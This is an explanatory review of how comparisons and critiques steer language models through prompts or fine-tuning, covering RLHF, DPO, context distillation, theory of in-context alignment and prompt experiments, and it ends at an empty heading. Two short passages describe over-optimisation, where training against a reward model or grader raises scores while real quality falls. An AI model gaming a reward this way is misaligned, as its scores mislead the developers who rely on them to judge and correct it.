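# Steering language models with comparisons and critiques, by prompting and by fine-tuning

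## What comparisons and critiques are, and two ways to use them

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots run on such programs, and the people who use or build them often want different answers from the ones they get. Describing the ideal answer in advance is hard, but reacting to an existing one is easier. People mainly react with comparisons, which are judgments that one answer to a request is better than another, or with critiques, which are written comments on what is good or bad about an answer or how to improve it. Either can be included in the text given to the model before it answers, or used to train the model further.

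### How a model writes, and what lasts

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the probability of the first token given the request, times the probability of the second given the request and the first, and so on (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). These probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set by training.

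The prompt is the text a model receives before it answers, made up of the request and anything else the user or a developer has added. In-context learning is when a model uses examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes its simplest form as putting a few similar examples before the request. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an already trained model.

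Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a user who wants the same behaviour in a new conversation has to supply the same text again. Some products store notes about a user and insert them into later prompts, but this is still prompting. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effect is present in every later conversation with that version of the model, whether or not the feedback suits the request. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of written feedback, sorts methods on this basis. A remark that step 3 contains an error redirects one answer, whereas a judgment that one response is better than another can become training data and affect all later responses.

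### A note declining an invitation

Suppose a user asks a model for a note declining a colleague's dinner invitation. The model writes:

> Dear Priya, I am so terribly sorry, but I won't be able to come on Saturday. I feel awful about it after all the trouble you've gone to. Work has been overwhelming, and my sister may be visiting, though she hasn't confirmed. Please forgive me. I promise to make it up to you, and again, I'm so sorry.

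The user asks for another version and gets two sentences:

> Thank you for inviting me on Saturday. I can't make it, but I hope you all have a lovely evening.

The user's judgment that the short note is better is a comparison. The request and both notes, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, form a preference pair. The request and the short note alone would be a demonstration. A critique of the long note might read: "Far too long, and it apologises four times. Thank her, decline once, and leave out the excuses." A refinement is a new answer that someone, usually the model, writes after reading the earlier answer and the critique: "Dear Priya, thank you for the invitation. I can't come on Saturday, but I hope it goes well." An annotated example is one that includes a comparison, a critique or both.

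(The vocabulary varies in the literature. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), "critique" means a rating of a single piece of behaviour, often just good or bad, with no written comment.)

As prompt text, the feedback could stand in front of a new request:

> A user once asked for a note declining a dinner invitation. The user preferred the reply "Thank you for inviting me on Saturday…" to the reply "Dear Priya, I am so terribly sorry…" and said of the second: "Far too long, and it apologises four times. Thank her, decline once, and leave out the excuses." Now write a note declining an invitation to a housewarming party.

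As a preference pair for training, it becomes a record with three fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | Write a note declining Priya's dinner invitation |
| Chosen | "Thank you for inviting me on Saturday…" |
| Rejected | "Dear Priya, I am so terribly sorry…" |

This record has no place for the critique, so a developer who trains on such pairs discards it. To use the critique, developers can store it with the request, the long note and an improved note, called a refinement. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) had a model write many refinements from an answer and its critique, picked the refinement most similar to the critique, and fine-tuned a model to produce it from the original input. They used the critique only to write and choose the refinement, before fine-tuning. According to Tayal and colleagues, some later methods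 keep the critique in the training text so that the model learns to use it to correct an answer. Developers can use feedback with the same wording for either prompting or fine-tuning. For example, a method called Chain of Hindsight fine-tunes models on text much like the prompt above.

A preference pair also contains a demonstration. Zeng and colleagues use the example of a student's email to a professor, where the demonstration is a polite reply and the preference data adds a rude one. If a model improves after seeing such a pair, the polite reply alone might have caused the improvement. An experiment can show that the comparison helped only if it also tests the good answer by itself. The chosen answer may not be good, since both answers often come from the model and the judge only picks the better one.

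### From preference pairs to new weights

The two best-known ways of training on pairs share a formula for how people choose, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score and treats a judge's choice as a noisy reading of the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the short note scores 2 and the long note 1, the sigmoid turns the gap of 1 into a probability of about 0.73 that a judge picks the short note. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give about 0.73. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a judge perceives each option's score plus a random disturbance. Earlier researchers used such models for perception and for choices between means of urban transport. If 27% of judges pick the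 long note, the formula fits equally well whether a minority has different taste or all judges share one taste that wavers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses pairs to build a reward model, which scores answers in place of a human judge. Developers usually modify a language model to output a single number, then train it until chosen answers outscore rejected ones. They minimise −log sigmoid(chosen score − rejected score), which is 0.31 when the short note leads by 2 to 1 and 1.31 when the scores are swapped. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers subtract a penalty for drift away from the starting model, because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. If training goes too far, the reward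 model's score keeps rising while real quality falls, which is called over-optimisation.

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3, is the classic case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank answers. The training used about 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 without human labels for the reinforcement learning. Judges then preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of head-to-head judgments (its win rate). The win rate was still 71% when GPT-3 had a few examples in its prompt. This isn't a controlled comparison of fine-tuning and prompting, though, because the training used far more human feedback than the prompt contained.

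Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), changes the weights from the pairs directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. RLHF aims for high scores minus a drift penalty, with β setting the penalty's strength. For any given scores, the best solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(score/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. Solving for the score gives β × log(new probability / old probability), plus a term that is the same for every answer to that request. Bradley-Terry uses only the gaps between scores, so the shared term cancels, and developers can minimise the same loss as before with these scaled log ratios in place of a reward model's scores. With β at 1, a model that has doubled the short note's probability and halved the long note's has an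 implied gap of log 4, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 0.8 for the short note. Each update raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with a stronger push for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without that weighting.

The judge can be another AI model. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs around a dollar or more in 2026, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. Lambert also describes human data as noisy but not very biased, and AI data as biased but not very noisy.

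### Moving a prompt into the weights

A developer who has found text that works in a prompt can use context distillation to train the model to answer as if that text were still there. The model with the text in its prompt acts as the teacher, and training brings the model without it, the student, towards the teacher's answers. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed this method because a long prompt takes up limited space and adds computing time whenever the model answers. Fine-tuning on the prompt's own words doesn't have the same effect, because it makes the model more likely to write text resembling the prompt. A model fine-tuned on the words of the invitation feedback, for example, might get better at writing complaints about long notes.

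*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) applied the method to instructions, explanations and worked examples. On a task of turning questions into database queries, it beat direct training on the same kind of examples by 9%, and repeated rounds could train in more examples than fit into one prompt. In a recent version, *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes the answers itself, without the context, and training then moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student is corrected on text it would actually produce. Lambert describes how the company Cursor used a related method to train its coding model, Composer 2.5. A judging model inserted hints where the coding model had gone wrong, and Cursor trained the coding model towards what it did with the hint. These methods can therefore train written feedback into the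 weights without first reducing it to a preference.

### How much a judgment carries

A bit is the most information that the answer to one yes-or-no question can hold. A comparison answers one such question, so *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) puts its content at one bit at most. It often holds less. If an observer could already predict with 73% confidence that the short note would win, the verdict adds about 0.84 bits on average. The verdict also doesn't show which difference mattered. The short note has fewer apologies, no excuses and no salutation, and any of these could explain the choice. Many pairs together can narrow this down, since judges who keep choosing short notes, with or without apologies, are probably reacting to length. But *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a plain choice doesn't precisely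 measure how strong the preference is.

In a critique, the user can say what the difference is and how to fix it. Lee and colleagues compare this to knowing which way the ground slopes, while having only comparisons is like taking a step and then finding out whether it led uphill. They offer this as an intuition, not a guarantee, because written feedback can be vague or contradict itself.

More informative feedback is not necessarily more useful to a model, because sometimes the model could have found the fault unaided. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised flawed answers with and without feedback on the flaw. On the study's naturalistic data, a large model fixed 70% of the problems without feedback and 89% with it, while a small model went from 26% to 53%. Feedback was therefore redundant for most of the problems given to the large model.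 The small model gained more from feedback but still failed on nearly half the problems.

Models can also fail to act on feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at a problem, with comments from a second model that had the correct answer but could not reveal it. On AIME, a mathematics competition, one Llama 4 model scored 26.7 percentage points higher with detailed comments than when told only that its answer was wrong. But the models generally levelled off below the accuracy that full use of the comments would have allowed, and on AIME even the best remained 15 to 25% short. Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the strongest model's persistent errors to its failure to use clear, accurate comments. The models date from early 2025, so the size of the shortfall is a poor guide to current ones, but the experiment separates the quality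 of feedback from how well models use it.

In training, a reward model also has to turn comments into scores. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this a hard problem because people express themselves imprecisely and use language differently across cultures.

### Three uses of a prompt

"Feedback in the prompt" can mean three different things, and evidence about one of them transfers poorly to the others.

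A developer can show the model examples from past requests. *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning* (2024) placed pairs of earlier answers, marked "top-rated" and "low-rated", before a new request. In another version, the model first wrote an instruction based on the pairs, and the final prompt contained that instruction instead of the pairs. Either way, the model has to generalise from past requests to a new one, for example from a request about a dinner at Priya's to one about somebody else's housewarming.

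A user can instead send back the current answer with a critique, as in the revision experiments above. The model then has to fix the faults the user pointed out in that one text. It may shorten the note perfectly and still write another long one the next day, so success at revision is weak evidence that the model has learned a general preference.

The third use is to prompt a model that grades answers. The prompt contains a rubric, which tells the grader what to look for and how to assign marks, and developers use the grades to train a different model. The feedback therefore changes the weights of the model being trained, but not the grader's. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used this method, with a strong language model standing in for the human expert. The stand-in expert wrote a rubric after seeing a set of answers, its own assessments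 of them and the grader's. Training with such rubrics recovered up to 35% of the performance gap to a strong baseline, with roughly 30 to 50 times fewer expert judgments. Nearly all of the gain came from the first correction of the grader. Training against the grader raised the expert's marks at first but led to over-optimisation within a few hundred steps.

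## Theory: how feedback in a prompt could act like training

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by gradient descent. The training software computes a loss, which measures how badly the model does on the training data. It then works out which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats. Prompting doesn't change the weights, but feedback in the prompt can still change the model's answers. Theorists have tried to explain this by looking for computations that could act like training while the model reads the prompt.

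### Gradient steps while reading

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, treat a prompt as a list of triplets, each with a request, an answer and a reward. The reward is a number rating the answer, and can come from a person, a program or the model itself. To simplify the mathematics, they replace text with lists of numbers. All the triplets share one request, x, and the ideal answer is W\*x for some unknown matrix W\*. The prompt never contains the ideal answer, so the network has to work towards it from flawed answers and their rewards.

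A developer could solve the same problem by ordinary training. The developer would take a model that answers Wx and adjust W until Wx lies closer to the high-reward answers than to the low-reward ones. For two answers, with y1 better than y2, Wang and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula and score each answer by minus its squared distance from Wx:

loss = −log sigmoid(‖Wx − y2‖² − ‖Wx − y1‖²)

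If x has length 1, one gradient step on this loss moves the model's answer by

shift = 2 × step size × p × (y1 − y2)

where p is the probability that the current model gives to the wrong ranking. The model's answer moves in the direction that leads from the rejected answer to the chosen one, and it moves further when the model has the ranking wrong. Suppose an answer is just the number of sentences in a note. The chosen note has 2, the rejected note has 5, and the model currently writes 4. Then p is about 0.95, and with a step size of 0.1 the model's answer drops by 0.57. If the model already wrote 3 sentences, p would be about 0.05 and the drop only 0.03.

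The proof shows how a transformer could make this move without changing its weights. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that hold a list of numbers for each token and update the lists layer by layer. For each token, an attention step computes a weighted average of information from other tokens. A function called softmax sets the weights in this average by turning scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, with the largest number for the highest score. Each attention head computes one such average, and a layer can have several heads. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

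The loss depends only on the gaps between the model's answer, Wx, and the answers in the prompt, so lowering the model's answer by 0.57 has the same effect on the loss as raising both of the prompt's answers by 0.57. Attention can't change W, but it can change the numbers that represent the answers. In Wang and colleagues' construction, one head multiplies the rewards by a very large number before the softmax, so that nearly all the weight falls on the best answer. A second head averages the answers, weighting each by how close it is to the model's current answer. The difference between the two results is p × (y1 − y2), which is exactly the quantity required for the gradient step.

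For more than two answers, the analysis uses the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on. This takes more layers because a softmax head can pick out only the top answer. In each layer, three heads handle the current best answer, and the feed-forward network then sharply lowers its reward so that the next layer finds the runner-up. With N answers, a single gradient step takes N − 1 layers.

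The rewards in the prompt act as training labels. Swapping the two rewards swaps y1 and y2 in the formula, which reverses the shift. Random errors in the rewards send some of the network's steps in the wrong direction, so feedback in a prompt can only be as good as the person or system grading the answers.

To check this, Wang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style networks on a stream of random problems of this kind. The default network did worse than explicit gradient descent on the same graded answers when the prompt contained few of them, and slightly better when it contained more, for example 14. Replacing some rewards with random numbers raised the errors of both. Networks without softmax or without the feed-forward part could hardly do the task. A network with one attention head did badly, while one with three did about as well as one with six. Five layers were far too few, and adding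 layers beyond 15 helped little.

The parts of the network that mattered are the ones the proof uses, but the number of steps doesn't match. Under the proof's construction, a 20-layer network that reads 14 answers has enough layers for only one gradient step, whereas the explicit gradient descent ran for 50 rounds. The trained network probably found a shorter way to reach a similar result. The match in parts isn't strong evidence about the mechanism either, since a different mechanism might also need softmax and feed-forward layers.

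### Carrying a preference over to a new request

Wang and colleagues also sketch a version with several requests in one prompt, where the attention heads separate the requests and find the best answer to each among that request's own candidates. This resembles a user sending back several attempts at the same note. It doesn't explain how a model could apply what it learns from one request to a different one, such as learning from a dinner invitation how to decline a housewarming.

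Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) study that kind of transfer in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They assume that each person gives a fixed weight to every feature of an answer, such as length or warmth, and that an answer's score is the weighted sum. The prompt contains one person's choices between pairs of answers, and the network has to predict that person's choice on a new pair. They analyse a one-layer transformer with linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. This network can do little more than add up the differences between chosen and rejected answers and multiply the total by a matrix fixed in training. Sun and colleagues prove that for some people, this network's predictions stay wrong no matter how many choices the prompt contains.

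This happens because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. Under Bradley-Terry, doubling a score gap from 3 to 6 raises the chance of choosing the better answer only from 95% to 99.8%. Someone who cares twice as much about length therefore makes nearly the same choices, and the total in the network barely moves when it should double. Sun and colleagues correct for this using response times, because people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the psychological model they borrow, the score gap equals the average choice (coded as +1 or −1) divided by twice the average response time. A network that receives this ratio can adapt to anyone, given enough examples and enough people of the same type to average over.

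They also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on simulated choices. From choices alone, it correctly predicted 92.5% of choices for people like those in its training data, but only 69.4% for people unlike them. When response times were added, its accuracy was 90.5% and 87.5%, respectively. On real choices between foods, with 16 examples in the prompt, response times raised accuracy for unfamiliar people from 63.1% to 70.5%.

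Sun and colleagues' proof doesn't support their broad claim that adaptation from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, even for expressive transformers. Choice frequencies contain information about the strength of a preference, since a 73% preference implies a smaller gap than a 95% one. A network that can compute curved functions, as GPT-2 can, could in principle undo the levelling off. GPT-2's drop on unfamiliar people may be due more to the narrow range of people in its training data. The theorem rules out one simple way of learning from comparisons in a prompt, but leaves open whether a deeper network can do better.

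### Scoring an answer by what the examples change

In-Context DPO (ICDPO), which Song, Fan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Instantly Learning Preference Alignment via In-context DPO*, rests on a different argument. It doesn't require the network to carry out gradient steps. It starts from the identity behind DPO:

score = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a term shared by all answers to the request

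DPO's inventors used the identity to train a new model from preferences. Song and colleagues use it in the other direction. Someone who already has an improved model and the original can compare their probabilities and read off a score for any answer. For the improved model, Song and colleagues take the same model with examples of good answers in its prompt. They can drop β and the shared term, since neither affects which answer to a given request comes out on top. That leaves

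score = log P(answer, with the examples in the prompt) − log P(answer, without them)

The model first writes several candidate answers with the examples in its prompt. The software then computes both log-probabilities for each candidate and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose there are two candidates:

| | Log-probability without examples | Log-probability with examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
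| Answer 1 | −40 | −35 | 5 |
| Answer 2 | −30 | −29 | 1 |

ICDPO selects answer 1 because the examples raised its probability more. They made answer 1 about 150 times as probable and answer 2 less than 3 times as probable. Answer 2 is still more probable overall, by a factor of about 22,000 without the examples and about 400 with them. Raw probability tends to favour short answers, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. The subtraction removes much of that bias.

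(Song and colleagues' papers define an answer's probability as the sum of its token probabilities. The identity needs the product, which is the same as adding up the logarithms, and the table follows the identity.)

The weak point is the assumption that a model with examples in its prompt behaves like a model optimised for the user's preferences. To support it, Song and colleagues use an approximation of attention without the softmax. The output is then a sum over all the tokens in the prompt, and it splits into a part from the request and a part from the examples. The part from the examples has the same form as a change to the weights:

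output ≈ (W from the request + ΔW from the examples) × query

Here the query is a list of numbers computed from the token being processed. The algebra is correct for linear attention, but it holds for any text placed before the request. A shopping list would also produce a ΔW, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that this change improves the answers.

The DPO identity has the same gap. For any two models that give every answer some probability, there is a reward for which the second model is optimal, given a penalty for drifting from the first. The score therefore always measures how much an answer resembles what the examples encourage. If all the examples are in French, French answers will score well. Whether the score tracks a user's preference depends on the examples and on how the model generalises from them, which has to be tested by experiment.

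The basic score uses demonstrations only. In a second version, Song and colleagues replace the model without examples by a model that has rejected answers in its prompt as if they were good ones:

score = log P(answer, with chosen examples) − log P(answer, with rejected examples)

This can change the selection. Suppose that with rejected examples in the prompt, answer 1 has a log-probability of −36 and answer 2 has −33. The new scores are 1 and 4, so the method selects answer 2. Answer 1 had gained almost as much from the bad examples as from the good ones, perhaps because all of them were written as emails. The rejected examples let the method subtract the effect of whatever both sets share. The comparison happens in the arithmetic afterwards, so the model never reads a pair or a label marking the better answer. Success with this score is therefore not evidence that a model can understand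 a comparison in its prompt.

The method also requires the model's probabilities for a given text. Song, Fan and colleagues (2024) could not get these from GPT-3.5-turbo in *ICDPO*, an earlier version of the paper. In their tests, choosing a candidate by the score gave better answers than choosing one at random.

### Critiques as directions

*Feedback Descent*, a method from Lee and colleagues, improves a text over many rounds. In each round, a judge compares a new version with the best one so far and explains the verdict. The verdict only determines whether the new version is accepted, while Lee and colleagues liken the explanation to the slope of the ground.

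To make this precise, they picture an answer as a point in a space with d dimensions, where each dimension is one independent way in which answers can vary. Quality is a smooth hill over that space. They assume that the hill has no false summits, and that a critique translates into a direction which on average points straight uphill, with random error in proportion to the slope. Under these assumptions, each revision is expected to close at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to the best possible answer:

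fraction closed = μα² / (L(α² + σ²))

Here μ measures how reliably a shortfall in quality comes with a slope, L measures how quickly the slope can change, α measures how strongly the critique's direction follows the slope, and σ measures how noisy that direction is. If L is 10 times μ, and α and σ are both 1, each revision closes 5% of the remaining gap, and about 1% of the original gap is left after 90 revisions. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula.

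For comparisons, Lee and colleagues analyse a judge who picks the best of N random guesses. The expected gap shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−2/d), where d is the number of dimensions. Halving the gap takes twice as many guesses in 2 dimensions and about 1,000 times as many in 20. Grid search also becomes exponentially slower as dimensions are added. Lee and colleagues present this as "motivation rather than rigorous guarantees", since real text isn't a smooth space.

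Even in the idealised setting, the contrast is smaller than it looks, because a critique that covers only one dimension, such as "too long", doesn't give the full uphill direction. Lee and colleagues show that the number of such critiques needed grows in proportion to d.

Comparisons can also do much better than random guessing, which causes the exponential slowdown in Lee and colleagues' examples. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) describes an algorithm that uses only comparisons and works on one dimension at a time. For a class of single-peaked functions that includes the hill in those examples, the number of comparisons grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions, d. If judges are equally reliable however close the two options are, it grows roughly in proportion to d, much as the number of one-dimension critiques does.

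Directions still have an advantage over comparisons when feedback is noisy. Jamieson and colleagues prove that if judges find close options harder to tell apart, as they typically do, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many comparisons. The same reduction takes about 10 times as many noisy readings of the slope. The case for critiques is therefore strongest when one comment covers several faults, or when the remaining differences are too small to judge reliably.

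In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) replace the picture of a hill with a set of hypotheses about what a good answer is. The learner discards hypotheses that conflict with the feedback. In their main example, it has to find a hidden solution with several steps and several options for each step. They measure difficulty by how many attempts, in the worst case, could still reveal something new about which solutions are right. The last column of the table gives values for 10 options and 5 steps, ignoring constant factors.

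| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows at most like | 10 options, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | options^steps | 100,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | options × steps | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | steps | 5 |
| The full correct solution | constant | 1 |

The first row is a right-or-wrong verdict rather than a comparison. Comparisons based on such verdicts would add little in this example, because any two wrong solutions would tie. The gain from critiques is exponential here because a solution gets no credit until every step is right. The gain would be smaller if a judge could tell which of two wrong solutions was closer to correct. The correct answer itself is the most informative feedback, so the example supports critiques only where nobody can easily write a demonstration.

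Xu and colleagues assume that the true hypothesis is in the learner's set, that the learner can tell which hypotheses fit the feedback, and that the feedback isn't misleading on average. Their guarantees apply to an algorithm called HELiX, in which a model generates several hypotheses and compares them to choose its next attempt. If past feedback is simply put in the prompt, the model may instead act on the first hypothesis that fits, and Xu and colleagues suspect that this simpler method has no general guarantee. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, HELiX collected more reward than simple prompting in Battleship and Minesweeper.

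### From possible weights to trained models

Wang and colleagues' theorem shows that, for some setting of its weights, a transformer performs gradient steps on a ranking loss while it processes a prompt. But developers train language models mostly to predict text, and the theorem gives no reason to think that this training produces those weights.

Training on the right task can produce the ability, whatever the mechanism. The small networks above are evidence of this, and so is *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026), which trained transformers on many decision problems, including navigation and the control of simulated machines. For each problem, the prompt contained only comparisons, either between two actions or between two sequences of actions. On new problems, without any change to their weights, the networks performed about as well as others that had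 received numerical rewards. But the new problems came from the same distribution as the training problems, and a formula generated the preferences. The networks were also trained specifically to use comparisons, which is not how an ordinary language model acquires its abilities.

For ordinary language models, the closest evidence is Wang and colleagues' experiment with Vicuna-7b, a small open chatbot. The model answered multiple-choice questions designed to reveal social bias, received a verdict on whether its answer was biased, and answered again. As the researchers replaced more of the correct verdicts with wrong ones, accuracy fell almost linearly. The theory predicts that bad feedback does harm, but so does a much simpler explanation. A chatbot trained to follow instructions will tend to change an answer when told it is biased and keep it when told it is fine, with no gradient steps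 involved.

A sharper test is to put pairs of past answers in the prompt, swap the labels "better" and "worse", and send a new request. If the model learns from the comparison, its new answer should shift toward the answers now labelled "better". If it only picks up the topic, tone or format of the examples, the swap should make little difference.

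## Experiments with annotated examples in the prompt

Several groups have tested whether an ordinary language model answers a new request better when past answers, marked as better or worse, come before the request in the prompt. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of the gains are out of date. The experiments are still useful for working out whether the gains came from the good answers, the bad answers or the critiques.

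### Popular and unpopular replies

In *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, Gao and Das took their examples from a StackExchange forum on cooking and from NoStupidQuestions, a Reddit forum where people can ask about anything. Readers vote on replies in both forums. Gao and Das wanted questions that people answer according to taste. For each past question, they used the top-rated reply as the good answer, treating popularity as a stand-in for preference.

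The worse answer in the experiments was either the lowest-rated human reply or the model's own default answer, written without any examples. Using the default answer is convenient because the developer has to collect only good answers. But no reader compared it with the top-rated reply, so it is only assumed to be worse.

From these pairs, Gao and Das built three prompts. Here is the layout, with the invitation notes as the example:

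| Text, in order | Examples only | Instruction only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past request: a note declining a dinner invitation | yes | no | yes |
| Marked "top-rated": "Thank you for inviting me on Saturday…" | yes | no | yes |
| Marked "low-rated": "Dear Priya, I am so terribly sorry…" | yes | no | yes |
| The model's own summary of the difference, such as "Be brief, thank the host once, leave out excuses" | no | yes | yes |
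| New request: a top-rated note declining a housewarming invitation | yes | yes | yes |

The summary resembles a critique, but the model writes it after reading the pair, so it adds no information from the user.

Gao and Das tested GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo (then the model behind ChatGPT) on 500 questions from each site. On Reddit questions, ChatGPT's answers with two demonstrations in the prompt beat its answers with no examples about 64% of the time. With the combined prompt, its answers beat the no-example answers 76% of the time. Because both figures are comparisons with the no-example answers, they don't show how often the combined prompt would beat the two demonstrations directly.

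The size of the improvement depends heavily on who is scoring. Gao and Das used GPT-4 as one judge and DialogRPT, a model trained to predict Reddit votes, as another. These are ChatGPT's scores on Reddit, with its default answers as the worse ones:

| Prompt | GPT-4's score | DialogRPT's score |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.531 | 0.602 |
| Two demonstrations | 0.583 | 0.645 |
| One pair | 0.659 | 0.663 |
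| Summary of the pair | 0.642 | 0.645 |
| Pair and summary | 0.701 | 0.663 |

Switching from two demonstrations to the combined prompt raised GPT-4's scores more than twice as much as adding the demonstrations had. DialogRPT's scores rose less than half as much from the switch as from adding the demonstrations. GPT-4's grading prompt included good and bad examples, which may have biased its scores toward answers that showed the same contrast. Its scores did correlate with human labels, at 0.58 on Reddit and 0.65 on StackExchange.

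On StackExchange the gains were small. GPT-4's score for ChatGPT's answers rose from 0.570 with two demonstrations to 0.603 with the combined prompt. BERT Score, which measures how closely an answer matches the top-rated reply, rose from 0.839 to 0.846. Gao and Das give 27 p-values for the combined prompt against two demonstrations, and all lie between 0.018 and 0.049, below the usual threshold of 0.05 but not by a wide margin.

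Prompt length probably doesn't explain the gains, since one pair takes up about as much space as two demonstrations. But only the prompts with pairs or summaries asked for a "top-rated" answer, and that wording might help by itself. Gao and Das also didn't have the model summarise only good answers, so some of the benefit of the combined prompt may come from analysing examples of any kind.

The default answers worked about as well as the low-rated human replies, and sometimes slightly better. Gao and Das suggest that people often vote a reply down because it is rude or promotes something, which chatbots rarely do. A default answer shows faults that the model has, such as a lack of detail or feeling. If this is right, a developer should choose bad examples that resemble the model's own mistakes, such as excessive apologies rather than insults for a model that apologises too much.

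Gains were larger when the target was clear. In one task, the model had to write a sentence containing five given words, and its own failures were used as the bad examples. GPT-4 succeeded 85% of the time with no examples, 90% with two demonstrations and 94.3% with the combined prompt. Gao and Das also had ChatGPT rewrite cooking answers in contrasting styles, such as concise and detailed. For that pair of styles, GPT-4's BERT Score rose from 0.880 with two demonstrations to 0.919 with the combined prompt.

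### Right and wrong solutions

None of these prompts contained a critique from outside the model. *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) tested critiques separately, using mathematics problems. All its main prompts contained the same eight questions with correct worked solutions. One version had nothing else, another added a wrong solution to each question, and a third added both the wrong solution and a critique explaining the mistake. Weaker models generated the wrong solutions, and GPT-4 wrote the critiques.

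They gave these prompts to seven models, using four datasets that range from school arithmetic to competition problems. The models had to solve new problems, correct faulty solutions, or judge whether a solution or a single step was right. On average, the models did best when the prompt contained wrong and right solutions without critiques. For solving problems, this prompt beat right solutions alone by 1.6 percentage points and the prompt with critiques by 1.9. For correcting solutions, the margins were 4.4 and 2.2 points. Removing the critiques helped in 88% of the combinations of model, dataset and task.

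The averages hide large differences between models. These are the percentages of new problems solved on GSM8K, the dataset of school arithmetic:

| Model | Right only | Wrong and right | Wrong, critique and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan Text G1 Express | 29.7 | 34.7 | 33.2 |
| Command R | 63.1 | 60.5 | 56.7 |
| Command R+ | 69.7 | 79.9 | 76.0 |
| Command R+ Refresh | 75.6 | 86.3 | 82.0 |
| Command R Refresh | 78.9 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
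| WizardLM | 91.3 | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.8 | 93.3 | 92.8 |

Command R did best with right solutions alone, and the same was true on two of the other three datasets. Wrong solutions can therefore lower scores, perhaps because a model copies the mistakes along with the format. Adding critiques lowered Command R's score further. WizardLM and Llama 3 had little room to improve on GSM8K, and current models would have even less.

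Adding wrong solutions makes a prompt longer, and the extra length alone might help. To check this, Alazraki and colleagues added six more right solutions instead, which made the prompts about equally long. The prompt with wrong solutions still did better in over 80% of comparisons. On GSM8K problems, however, the extra right solutions produced most of the gain. They raised Command R+ from 69.7% to 77.2%, compared with 79.9% for the wrong solutions. Command R+ Refresh rose from 75.6% to 85.2% with the extra right solutions and to 86.3% with the wrong ones. The evidence that models learn something extra from mistakes is stronger on the competition problems, where six of the seven models solved more with wrong solutions than with additional right ones.

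Another possibility is that models benefit from seeing any two solutions to the same problem. In a preliminary test, Alazraki and colleagues gave Command R+ two right solutions per question. It solved 76.9% of GSM8K problems, compared with 81.1% when it saw one wrong and one right solution. The gap was wider when the model had to correct faulty solutions, at 51.6% compared with 63.0%. This supports the view that the error itself is informative. However, the test covered only one model, and the difference in solving was just half a percentage point on ASDiv, another dataset of word problems.

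One reason the critiques didn't help is that the models could often work out the mistake for themselves. Alazraki and colleagues had four experts in the subject rate 300 explanations that models wrote while judging new solutions. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average was 0.68 when the prompt contained only right solutions and 0.98 when it also contained wrong ones. Adding critiques raised it only to 1.01.

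Redundancy alone doesn't explain why the critiques did harm. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that critiques impose unnecessary constraints. The critiques were also very specific. One explained that a solver should have multiplied the calories in a bag of cookies by the number of bags instead of dividing. This doesn't help with a problem about fish in an aquarium, and it gives the model more irrelevant text to read. A critique of the answer a model is revising doesn't have this drawback.

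### Why taste may be different

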